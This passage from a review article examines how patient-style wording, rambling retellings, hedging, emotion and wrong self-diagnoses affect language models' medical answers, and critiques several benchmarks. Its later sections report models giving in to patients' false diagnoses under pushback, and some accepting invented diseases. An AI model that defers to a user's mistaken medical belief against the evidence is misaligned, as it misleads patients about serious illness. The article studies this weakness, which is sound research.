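The edits are also questionable. A program replaced each medical term with the candidate closest to it in a numerical representation of meaning. One published example changes "fever" to "pyrexia", which makes the text more technical, and another changes "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) to "stethoscope", an instrument. The edits to sentence structure also replaced terms with related ones. In Alkaeed's example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel-shaped chest. The model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text, but fluid in the lungs after the structural edit. Either the new order or a new term could have caused the error.

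A high similarity score does not reliably show that an altered patient description has kept its meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score because they share most of their words.

### Recent models

All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The closest test of a current model is *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), which presented the same cases in different patient registers over 115,200 model calls. In a case-by-case comparison of two registers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave the same main diagnosis in 378 of 400 cases. In the other 22, only a detail differed, such as whether "stable angina" came with the note that one artery was narrowed. Results in Chinese and English agreed.

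Counting all 22 changes in the 400 cases gives a flip rate of 5.5%, not far below the 7% of the most consistent small models, but none of the changes was to a different disease. With no such change in 400 cases, the true rate for similar cases is probably below 1%. The full replies still varied considerably in wording, with a median similarity of 0.66 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In the English version, replies to the different registers were about as similar to the replies to neutral text as the study's baseline for ordinary variation would predict. A patient who compared two such replies might well think the diagnosis had changed when only the phrasing had.

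The contrast with the small models fits the idea that stronger models cope better with everyday language, though the two experiments also scored answers differently. A small model that rates options B and C almost equally must still choose one, so a slight change in wording can change its answer. Gemini wrote its diagnosis in free text, and a reviewer could see that two phrasings meant the same thing. The idea also fits evidence from simulated consultations. In *MedDialBench* (2026), poor expression by the patient did not significantly lower the accuracy of recent models as long as the patient still conveyed the facts, whereas invented facts lowered it by 19 to 31 points.

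### How edited texts differ from patients' messages

Suppose an experimenter applies these rules to the clinician's note about the man with the heart attack, replacing medical terms with everyday ones and adding two typos:

> 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood presure. Two hours of central, crushing chest pain spreading to the left arm, with sweating and feeling sick. Began on climbing stairs; not releived by rest. No fever or cough.

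Diagnosing the heart attack from this text shows that a model can handle misspellings such as "presure", but a clinician has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. The text still gives the duration, the position of the pain and the side of the body, and it lists what the man does not have. His own message was vague about the time, did not say which arm, and ended by mentioning the curry.

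Deleting words does not reproduce his omissions either. When a program removes "icterus" from "scleral icterus and", the broken grammar shows a reader that something is missing. The man never mentioned fever or cough, yet his message reads as if it were complete. Uncovering such omissions depends on choosing the right follow-up questions, and an experiment with a single message and a list of options doesn't allow any.

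People's errors also tend to occur together. Someone who is frightened may type badly, lose track of time and settle on a comforting theory in the same message, but most of these experiments make only one kind of change at a time. The programs also choose which words to misspell more or less at random, whereas people probably misspell "metformin" more often than "stairs", and a drug's name can be the best clue to a condition the patient forgot to mention. Some researchers have added typos to patients' messages instead of exam questions, but they scored the treatment advice rather than the diagnosis.

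In *SymptomAI* (2026), Gemini included the right diagnosis among its first five guesses in 91.5% of 50 structured vignettes, which averaged 78 words, and in 72.6% of 1,228 conversations with laypeople, which averaged 748 words. This 19-point gap is far larger than any average loss from everyday terms in the experiments above, so more than vocabulary may be involved. But the vignettes covered different illnesses from the conversations, and some of the illnesses in the conversations may have been harder to diagnose.

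## Experiments with long, rambling patient accounts

Length may explain part of that gap, because the SymptomAI conversations were almost ten times as long as the vignettes. In a rambling account, a model has to find a few relevant facts among digressions, repetitions and second thoughts, and swapping single words doesn't test this. Some researchers have therefore asked a language model to retell whole cases as a patient might. These retellings sound more natural than exam questions with random typos, but a model that writes freely can invent symptoms.

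### The Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark

Mama and colleagues built their benchmark, published in September 2025, from *SymbiPredict* (Tucker, 2024), a dataset that links symptoms to diseases. They took sets of symptoms from it and had a language model turn each set into three first-person accounts: one without noise, one with medium noise (80–220 words) and one with heavy noise (150–390 words). The disease linked to the symptoms was the correct answer for all three. They report 3,600 triplets.

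Mama and colleagues then trained three classifiers, programs that assign each text to one of a fixed set of diseases. The classifiers were BERT, a Google language model from 2018; ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes; and Flan-T5, a later Google model that writes its answer as text. The researchers trained all three on clean accounts only and tested them at every noise level.

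| Model | Accuracy: clean | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Errors: clean | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 86.7% | 79.2% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 20.8% |
| ClinicalBERT | 97.9% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 97.1% | 92.5% | 87.1% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 12.9% |

BERT gave about a fifth fewer correct answers on heavily noisy text than on clean text, and it was wrong twelve times as often. Flan-T5 was wrong more than four times as often. Mama and colleagues describe a consistent drop in performance as the text gets noisier, but ClinicalBERT made fewer errors with heavy noise than with medium noise.

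### A follow-up with the same scores

In August 2026, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* presented the comparison again with a fourth classifier. It is not an independent replication, because its two authors, Apartsin and Aperstein, also co-wrote the first paper, and all nine scores for BERT, ClinicalBERT and Flan-T5 are identical. The paper is a survey whose case studies, including this one, came from student projects on a university course. It also cites the first paper as reporting "the same pattern", which could lead a reader to count one experiment twice.

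The follow-up explains more fully than the first paper how the dataset was built. Llama 3.1-8B rewrote 1,200 clean descriptions, covering 24 diseases, once with medium noise and once with heavy noise. That makes 3,600 texts including the originals, so the first paper probably had 1,200 triplets rather than the "3,600 triplets" it reports.

The new classifier, naive Bayes, is much simpler and ignores word order. It learns from the training texts how strongly each word is associated with each disease, then picks the disease that best fits the words in a new text. It scored 93.8% on clean text, 79.2% with medium noise and 77.5% with heavy noise. Its drop of 16.3 points from clean text to heavy noise was smaller than BERT's 19.1, and it finished only 1.7 points behind BERT, although Apartsin and Aperstein write that it "collapses" under heavy noise. Since it got 94% of the clean cases right without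 using word order, most of those cases probably depend on a few telltale words and require little medical reasoning.

All twelve scores are consistent with a test set of 240 cases, a fifth of the 1,200. On a set of that size, ClinicalBERT would have made 39 errors with medium noise and 33 with heavy noise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Flan-T5 is the most robust model in both papers because of its lead over ClinicalBERT under heavy noise, which would be two cases.

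These scores come from classifiers much smaller than current chatbots. BERT and ClinicalBERT have at most a few hundred million parameters. The classifiers were also trained only on clean accounts, so part of their drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar style, whereas a chatbot's training data already includes a great deal of rambling text.

The classifiers also had an easier task than a chatbot because they chose from a list. *CLEAR* (2026) measured how much a short list helps by giving models medical questions with one right and one wrong option, then adding more wrong options. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when there was only one wrong option, and each additional one lowered its accuracy and that of the other models.

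### When noise changes the right answer

Mama and colleagues published one triplet in full, for a patient with psoriasis, a chronic skin disease.

| | Clean | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 26 words | About 110 words | About 225 words |
| Skin | Sensitive, easily irritated | Red, tender, easily irritated | Sensitive, red, a rash, terrible itching, hives |
| Trigger | Changes in temperature or humidity | The same | Warm weather, a new scarf |
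| Nails | Dents | Dents "like little holes" | Uneven dents |
| Onset | Sudden | Perhaps one or two months ago | Sudden, after a storm last month |
| Asides | None | A sunburn in youth | High pollen counts, a new cat, "something in the air" |

The medium version is mostly noise of the right kind, since it makes the date vague and adds a sunburn from long ago but keeps the symptoms. However, it also improves one clue, because small pits in the nails are a typical sign of psoriasis and "little holes" describes them better than "dents".

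The itching in the heavy version is common in psoriasis, but hives are not a symptom of it, and together with the pollen and the cat they suggest an allergy. The trigger also changes, from shifts in temperature or humidity in the clean version to warm weather, although sunshine eases psoriasis in most patients. The dented nails still favour psoriasis, so a careful doctor might suspect both conditions. The benchmark counts "allergy" as wrong, even though the text contains real evidence for it.

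This lowers even a perfect reader's score. In an invented example, the clean account makes psoriasis four times as likely as allergy, so its probability is 80% if those are the only candidates. If the hives, pollen and cat are together ten times as common in accounts of allergy as in accounts of psoriasis, the odds of psoriasis to allergy become 4 to 10, and the probability of psoriasis falls to 29%. A perfect reader would now answer "allergy" and be marked wrong, because the answer key still has "psoriasis".

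Allergy was probably among the possible answers. The clean set may well be the public dataset described in *Symptoms Disease Text Classification*, the page of a software project. That dataset is the same size, with 1,200 texts on 24 diseases, and its list of diseases includes both allergy and drug reaction.

One example isn't enough to establish how often this happened, and neither paper describes checking the facts. Llama kept the diagnosis label when it rewrote a description, but the symptoms could still have changed. Noisier descriptions are also longer, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the classifiers lost accuracy because of the style, the false clues or the length.

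### Retellings with a check on the facts

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) addressed several of these problems. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell 1,000 MedQA cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient preoccupied with money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition in metaphors. A model checked each retelling for every original fact, and Gemini rewrote any that left something out. Three physicians then rated 300 of the retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

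Twelve models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinical version, 54.6% on the money-and-work version and 53.1% on the family-and-tradition version. Every model did worse on both patient versions than on the clinical one, with an average drop of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). Some questions were about treatment or tests, but the drop was similar on diagnosis questions alone, at 10.2 points for the 11 models with a published figure.

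The clinical retellings averaged 117 words, and the patient versions averaged 261 and 301. When Singh and colleagues split the cases by length, the loss was 9.4 points in the shorter half and 9.8 in the longer half. Extra words therefore seem to do little harm once an account is long. The split is weaker evidence about the effect of going from 117 words to more than 200, because nearly all the patient versions exceed 200 words.

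The audit checked that nothing was missing, but it could let additions through. Three AI judges later looked for additions that could affect diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy. They found at least one in 79–94% of the patient versions, depending on the judge and the voice. Since additions were this common even with an audit, and Llama had no auditor, the psoriasis example is probably not a rare accident.

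The number of additions doesn't explain the loss, which was still 9.4 points on the 344 questions where neither patient version had more than one addition. But a count treats all additions alike, and one mention of hives can mislead a model more than five harmless details. Some of the loss came from patient versions that gave the age only indirectly. On the 106 questions where both patient versions stated the age and neither had more than one relevant addition, the loss was 6.5 points, with a wide interval of 2.6 to 10.5.

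The clinical version can also make the diagnosis too easy. In one case, a shopkeeper has Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. In the original exam question, he "sometimes behaves very rudely to the customers". In the clinical version, this becomes "social disinhibition", a hallmark of frontotemporal dementia, while the patient versions describe only the behaviour. Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease from the clinical version. Only two did so from either patient version, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

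Singh and colleagues argue that the models mistook a metaphor for a symptom, because the man in the family-and-tradition version says he does not see "phantoms or spirits". But in the money-and-work version he says he "ain't seeing things", and the text ends with the whole original question, which also rules out hallucinations. Eight models also chose Lewy body dementia for this version, so a misread metaphor can't be the full explanation. The clinical retelling may have given the models part of the diagnosis by naming the behaviour.

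In 84 cases, Gemini had added the complete original question to the end of the money-and-work version, and accuracy was still 6.8 points below the clinical version. Missing facts can't explain that loss, so these cases would be the strongest evidence that rambling itself does harm if the same doubt didn't apply to them. Some of the loss could arise because the clinical retelling was more helpful than the original question. Testing the original question alone would show how much.

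Singh and colleagues also set Gemini's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.25 for the clinical voice and 0.90 for the patient voices. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of voice from that of temperature.

### A single irrelevant sentence

Adding one sentence to an otherwise unchanged question avoids most of these difficulties. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) introduced MedDistractQA, a test that adds a remark which either mentions an unrelated health condition or uses a medical word in a non-medical sense. These remarks lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%.

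In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the remarks as distracting as they could. For each exam question, a language model wrote eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, and the researchers kept the one sentence that drew that model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students at a medical school judged 100 of the resulting questions, and neither thought any of the sentences changed the correct answer. Nine models, including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy, compared with 7 to 13 on MedDistractQA.

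In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1-8B changes its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". When the model reasons in writing, it calls the parrot a red herring but still uses it as a clue.

Hong and colleagues also blocked four models from using the added sentence when they processed the text after it. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the level without the sentence. When the added sentence pointed to the correct option instead, accuracy was 78.5%, and blocking the sentence lowered it to 65.0%. An irrelevant detail can therefore pull a model towards whichever answer it resembles, right or wrong. This is much better evidence than the association of curry with indigestion. However, a real patient's digression will rarely resemble one of four answer options so closely.

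### What a sound benchmark would need

A fact check must catch symptoms that the noisy account adds, such as hives, as well as those it leaves out, such as fever. The automatic checker that Mansouri and colleagues built into their simulated patient checks for invented facts. Doctors who see only the noisy account should also give their own diagnosis. If most of them answer "allergy" for the psoriasis patient, the case should be given a new answer key or dropped.

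Comparing short texts with long ones is not enough to control for length. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) made this comparison for questions about hospital records, and Llama 3.3-70B scored 96.6% on the shortest quarter and 92.6% on the longest. But the quarters contained different patients and questions, so length may not have caused the drop. Another model fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its input limit. BERT's limit is 512 tokens, and a 390-word account comes close to it.

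A better design would present each case in four versions: short and orderly, short and rambling, long and orderly, and long and rambling. The long, orderly version could include appointment times and other details irrelevant to the diagnosis. Any difference between the two long versions would come from the rambling, if the same model wrote both at the same temperature.

People would have to write at least some of the accounts. In the family-and-tradition version, the shopkeeper says that words hide from him "like shy birds in a thicket", then recites his blood pressure and his score on a memory test. Few patients would do either. Singh and colleagues treat these voices as controlled templates, not as portraits of real communities. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis could supply their first description of their symptoms, if they wrote it before seeing a doctor. Real patients leave things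 out, so doctors would also have to mark which facts each account contains. Researchers could then report results for complete and incomplete accounts separately.

The benchmark should also test current models and let them answer in free text. Singh and colleagues tested twelve models and found that the larger ones were no less affected, but the largest had only 24 billion parameters. Gemini 4 Carbon was stable across patient registers, which suggests that a stronger model would lose less accuracy, though a change of register is a milder test than a long digression. If noise makes a strong model's answers switch between right and wrong in 5% of cases, distinguishing a one-point loss from chance would take about 2,000 cases, more than eight times the probable size of the test set that Mama and colleagues used.

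## Experiments with hedging, emotion and self-diagnosis

Unlike a rambling retelling, which changes a case's length, style and details together, some experiments keep the patient's symptoms the same. They change only how sure or upset the patient sounds, or add the patient's own theory of what is wrong. The man with the heart attack sounded upset and offered a theory when he wrote that he was scared and that it might be the curry. Researchers have mostly tested the effect of tone by asking models for advice, and the effect of patients' theories by asking for a diagnosis, so the two effects are hard to compare.

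### Tone and advice about self-care

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on tone, edited patients' messages and examined what models advised the patient to do next. It used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary of the patient's record and a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions. It excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer. Four models replied to every text: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters.

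Llama 3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other medical resource. These are recommendations about care, not diagnoses.

Replies vary from run to run, so the researchers sampled each one three times and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed between runs on unedited text. The table gives the result, in percentage points, for the advice on managing at home.

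| Edit | How they made it | Increase in changed advice | Increase in changes towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Llama 3-8B added exclamations and intensifiers | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | Llama 3-8B added hedges | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | Llama 3-8B exchanged the gender markers | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | Llama 3-8B deleted the gender markers | 7.4 | 3.1 |
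| Typos | A program altered 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | A program put them in place of full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | A program added them at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | A program changed the capitals | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | A program changed the small letters | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that altered messages raised suggestions of self-care by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, that figure refers to advice that changed in either direction. The paper reports an average increase of about 4.6 points in changes towards self-care, but the nine figures in its table average 3.8.

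Even the smaller number overstates the shift away from care, because it leaves out changes towards more care. If both columns use the same total, as the definitions suggest, the rest of each increase was towards more care. Colourful language would then have moved about as many extra answers towards care (6.4 points) as away from it (6.5), and hedging would have moved more than twice as many towards care as away. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy over all the cases did not change.

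The advice on whether to see a clinician is better evidence of a shift away from care. Averaged over the edits, changes from "visit" to "no visit" rose by 3.8 points while changes of any kind rose by only 2.8, so changes from "no visit" to "visit" must have become rarer. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, and do not claim that a particular edit will reliably change them in one direction.

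The ranking of the edits is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the test with the models' randomness switched off, colourful language changed 25.5% of the answers about self-care, fewer than hedging (27.0%) or swapped gender (32.5%). These figures are hard to interpret because the same table lists 24% for the unedited text, which should be zero when a model gives the same answer every time.

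The experiment did test diagnosis, on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, but Gourabathina and colleagues left out the two tone edits because clinicians had written those cases. The test therefore doesn't show how tone affects diagnosis. The other seven edits lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 8.7 points when the model read the whole case at once. Typos lowered it by 7.0 points, while swapping gender and removing all the capitals each lowered it by 7.7. Losses this uniform are surprising, given how little most wording changes did in the experiments with everyday terms, and something common to all the edited versions may have caused part of them.

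### Differences between women and men

After most edits, the models changed their advice on whether to see a clinician more often for women than for men, and they more often wrongly told women not to go. Self-care advice varied more for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to manage at home. When the text had extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

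The women and men in these collections had different complaints, which could explain some of the gap. Swapping the gender markers within a case removes that difference. The swap changed self-care advice 7.8 percentage points more often than a rerun would, an effect only slightly larger than that of typos.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, yet the advice still differed between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it took for women. One possible reason for these differences is that the guesses depended on the complaint. If GPT-4 tended to guess "male" when a case sounded serious, for example, the seriousness of the case could explain the difference in its advice.

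### Medical students as a comparison

A change of advice is a fault only if a good clinician would have kept the same advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with 36 medical students, using 800 texts made from 200 cases. Half of the cases came from the same cancer and Reddit collections, and each appeared in its original form and in four edited versions: gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language and colourful language. The other half were exam-style and dermatology cases, and each appeared as the original, a simulated conversation and a summary of that conversation.

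Three students answered the same three yes-or-no questions about each text, and no student saw two versions of one case. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a 70-billion-parameter Palmyra-Med model also answered the questions.

Llama 3-8B again made the tone edits. The hedging prompt was "Add uncertain language to this patient message to make the patient sound more unsure", followed by lists of hedges ("well, kind of, sort of, possibly, maybe") and verbs ("think, suppose, seem, imagine"). The emotion prompt was "Add colorful language to this patient message to make the patient sound more expressive", with lists of exclamations ("hey, oh"), expletives ("wow, woah") and intensifying adverbs ("really, very, quite").

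Neither prompt included an instruction to keep the medical facts. In one published example, the original message describes a 58-year-old woman having chemotherapy for bowel cancer that has spread, who feels lightheaded and "almost passed out" on getting up. In the hedged version, she thinks she "might have almost passed out", wonders whether it is "possibly due to low blood pressure", and suggests drinking some water. In the colourful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room.

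Both edits change the content as well as the tone. The first weakens a symptom and adds a theory, and the second adds a question about emergency care. They also made the texts much longer. The average Reddit post grew from 164 words to 264 with hedging and 237 with colourful language.

The students recommended self-care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and nearly always recommended a test or referral. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the edits to style and gender affected the models' choices more than the students'.

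That conclusion depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to the original text helps predict the answer to the edited one. It is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model advises self-care in one of 50 cases when given the original texts and in none when given the edited ones. Only one answer has changed, but the mutual information is zero because the second answer is "no" whatever the first one was. Now suppose a student advises self-care in 25 of the 50 cases for each version, but changes ten answers between them, five in each direction. The student scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and so appears more consistent than the model despite changing ten times as many answers.

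Other figures in the paper suggest that colourful language did affect the students. Their majority answer about self-care matched the models' 38% of the time on the original cancer cases and 94% of the time when colourful language was added. On the Reddit posts, agreement rose from 54% to 84%. Most of the models hardly ever advised self-care for the original cancer cases, so most of the rise on those cases probably came from students who stopped advising it when the patient sounded alarmed. The finding that people are steadier than models is therefore shaky for emotional language.

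### When a patient's doubt is evidence

The students may have been right to change their minds, because a patient who is unsure about a symptom is less likely to have it. Researchers still usually call hedging and emotion non-clinical information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of chemotherapy patients who nearly faint need urgent treatment, compared with 5% of those who only feel a little woozy. If patients who write "I almost passed out" are right 90% of the time, the chance that one of them needs urgent treatment is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5%, or 27.5%. If patients who write "I think I might have almost passed out" are right only 60% of the time, the chance is 20% by the same calculation. A perfect reader would be slightly less worried by the hedged message, but the advice should probably stay the same, because 20% is far too high to keep someone with advanced cancer at home.

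Hedging can also be a habit of speech. If a person puts "I think" in front of everything, the phrase carries no information about the symptom, and a model that gives the symptom less weight because of it will underestimate how ill that person is. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their tone edits partly because earlier research associates uncertain and colourful language with women's writing. If women do hedge more out of habit, a model that takes hedges at face value will discount women's symptoms more often than men's. A model given only a single message cannot reliably tell habitual hedging from real doubt.

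Emotion can carry information in the same way, since people tend to be more frightened by worse symptoms. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite real patients' messages as neutral medical descriptions, which removed emotion and other personal elements. Several leading models then gave shorter lists of possible diagnoses. A larger share of the listed diagnoses were plausible, but the lists covered fewer of the conditions that were highly likely or too dangerous to miss. The rewriting may have removed useful clues, but a simpler explanation is that shorter lists usually cover fewer conditions.

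### Practising physicians

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made a stronger comparison with ten physicians, who had 12 years of experience on average. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of three physicians on the unedited text. GPT-4o made the edits and was also one of the five models tested. Its accuracy on the unedited text was 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' average of 90.5%, but fell by 10.1 points when the patient's language became colourful. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the unedited text but lost at most 3.6 points with any edit.

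The models tended to err towards too much care. Most recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. This is the opposite of the 2025 headline about self-care. The two experiments used almost entirely different models, so the direction may depend on the model, and neither result can safely be used to predict what a current chatbot would advise.

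Because an edit may change the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases across four edits, two of tone and two of gender.

| Reader | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
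| Llama 3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' consistency is unsurprising because the researchers selected the cases for it. The models' losses are more informative, because two of the five models changed their recommendations considerably in cases where most physicians saw no reason to. The averages combine tone and gender, so they don't show how much of the loss came from tone. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer from a physician doesn't prove that the edit preserved the facts. A physician might find the hedged message less worrying and still want to see the patient.

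*DischargeSim* (2025) simulated conversations between models and patients leaving hospital. The models gave more supportive replies to anxious patients, while the factual quality of the replies stayed fairly stable. The models were explaining care after a hospital stay and did not make diagnoses.

### Wrong self-diagnoses

A theory such as "maybe its just the curry" differs from fear because it names a particular cause. *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications* (Ziaei and Schmidgall, 2023) was an early test of such theories, using 400 MedQA questions. After each case description, it added a sentence saying the patient "is convinced that various medical sources suggest the correct answer is" a randomly chosen wrong option.

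| Model | Accuracy without the theory | With a wrong theory | Loss (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 73% | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 37% | 16 | 30% |
| PaLM | 45% | 26% | 19 | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 26% | 10 | 28% |

GPT-4 answered about eight fewer questions correctly, a drop that could be due to chance. The other three models lost more than a quarter of their correct answers, and PaLM and Llama 2 scored close to the level of random guessing among four or five options.

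The added sentence pushes the model harder than most patients would. It claims support from medical sources and refers to "the correct answer", which only makes sense in an exam. Some of the questions also did not ask for a diagnosis. In the published example, a man has overused a nasal decongestant, and the question asks for a likely consequence. He is convinced that it is permanent loss of smell.

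Every self-diagnosis in the test was wrong, so believing the patient could only lower a model's accuracy. Real patients are sometimes right, especially about an illness they have had before. Wrong self-diagnoses lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 16 points. If correct ones raised it by 24 points, a hypothetical figure, believing patients would improve accuracy overall if they were right more than 40% of the time. Ideally, a model would treat the self-diagnosis as one piece of evidence and give it little weight when the symptoms clearly point to something else.

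### How firmly the theory is put

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) varied how confidently a wrong opinion was expressed. They tested eight models on the 1,273 questions of MedQA's official test set and on a harder set called Medbullets. The opinion came from other physicians instead of the patient. In the firm version, these physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer, while in the hedged version they thought it "might not be" the answer.

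Firm wording misled the models more than hedged wording, and had more effect than anything else the researchers varied. An opinion from an experienced physician also did more harm than one from an inexperienced physician. This suggests that hedging hurts when patients describe a real symptom, because it weakens good evidence, but helps when they offer a mistaken theory, because it makes the theory easier for the model to ignore.

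GPT-4o was the most easily misled of the eight models, although GPT-4 had barely changed its answers in 2023. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's models had become more deferential, because one test used a doctor's authority to reject the right answer, while the other had a patient propose a wrong one.

The models based on Llama 3 were hardly affected by the misleading opinion and sometimes did better with it. A summary of the experiment, *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, attributes these gains to the mention of the correct option in the prompt. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed that mention. Naming an answer, even to reject it, seems to have made the models more likely to choose it, much as the mention of the parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers made Llama more likely to choose "teardrop cells".

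### One message or an argument

A patient can offer a theory at the start or after the model has answered. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It paired each of 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites, with a plausible false claim.

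When the claim came in the first message, the models gave a wrong answer that agreed with it in 2.5% of trials. When the user raised it after a correct answer, the models changed their answer to agree with it 7.0% of the time. For users who presented themselves as laypeople, the rates were 2.0% and 5.1%. In half of the trials, the models' instructions included the correct answer. In the other half, the rate for claims in the first message was 3.7%.

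These rates are low compared with the losses that Ziaei and Schmidgall measured, but the questions were about medical facts. Symptoms in a case history often fit several diseases, which leaves more room for a suggestion to change the answer. Ping and colleagues point out that *SycEval*, an earlier test on MedQuAD questions, found the opposite effect of timing, with models agreeing more often with a claim in the first message, so the question is unsettled.

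*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) ran single-message tests of about 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) report in *The Patient Is Always Right?* that it found larger models were better at resisting the user's false belief, but that models which reason in writing before they answer may use the reasoning to justify that belief.

Manoranjan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of self-diagnosis on recent models. They rewrote 1,391 cases in the first person and had nine models list the five most likely diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then argued for a different diagnosis in three further messages, without adding any symptoms. The experiment therefore measures resistance to pushback more than the effect of a single opening message, although the models made most of their changes after the first objection.

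When the patient argued for a wrong diagnosis taken from the case's own answer options, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. The two commercial models, which power the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants, did so less often, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient suggested a disease that does not exist, Gemma-3-27B adopted it in 50.0% of conversations and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with medical training, in 26.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

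When patients argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis on the MedQA cases, top-1 accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 points, depending on the model. The two commercial models each lost about 12 points. Not all of this loss came from deferring to the patient's theory. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than they did with most of the patients who named one. GPT-5.6 Luna also dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it was most confident in after a patient asked neutral follow-up questions, so it would probably have lost some accuracy in any longer conversation.

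How often models gave in also depended on the patient's story. They gave in most often, in 43.0% of conversations, to patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. The averages for patients who cited websites, cited another AI system or wanted to avoid a frightening diagnosis ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%. Some people with rare diseases have been dismissed for years, so such a history is weak evidence of a rare disease, but it can't justify a diagnosis that the symptoms contradict.

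GPT-4's 2-point loss in 2023 and the newer models' 12-point losses in 2026 came from different tests, so they don't show a decline. GPT-4 read one sentence and chose from a list, while the newer models faced three rounds of objections and named the disease themselves. Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and many of the cases still contained clinical terms that few patients would use. In the newer results, the commercial models nearly always rejected an invented disease but sometimes accepted a plausible one. Repeating the 2023 test on these models would show how much a patient's theory in a single message still affects their accuracy.

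### Comparing tone with a suggested diagnosis

A preliminary experiment in *Green Shielding* offers the fairest comparison of tone and stated beliefs, because it tested both on the same diagnosis questions. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 questions from MedQA and 921 from the harder MedXpertQA, without the answer options. The model answered 59.9% of the MedQA questions and 19.3% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. To test tone, they added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety or rewrote the case in the first person. To test stated beliefs, they added one that contradicted the model's original answer.

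Changes of tone had smaller effects than changes of format or content (including the stated belief), but they still switched some answers between right and wrong. The comparison somewhat favours finding a larger effect for the belief, because the researchers tailored it to the answer the model had given, but did not tailor the anxious sentence. It also involved only one fairly small model.

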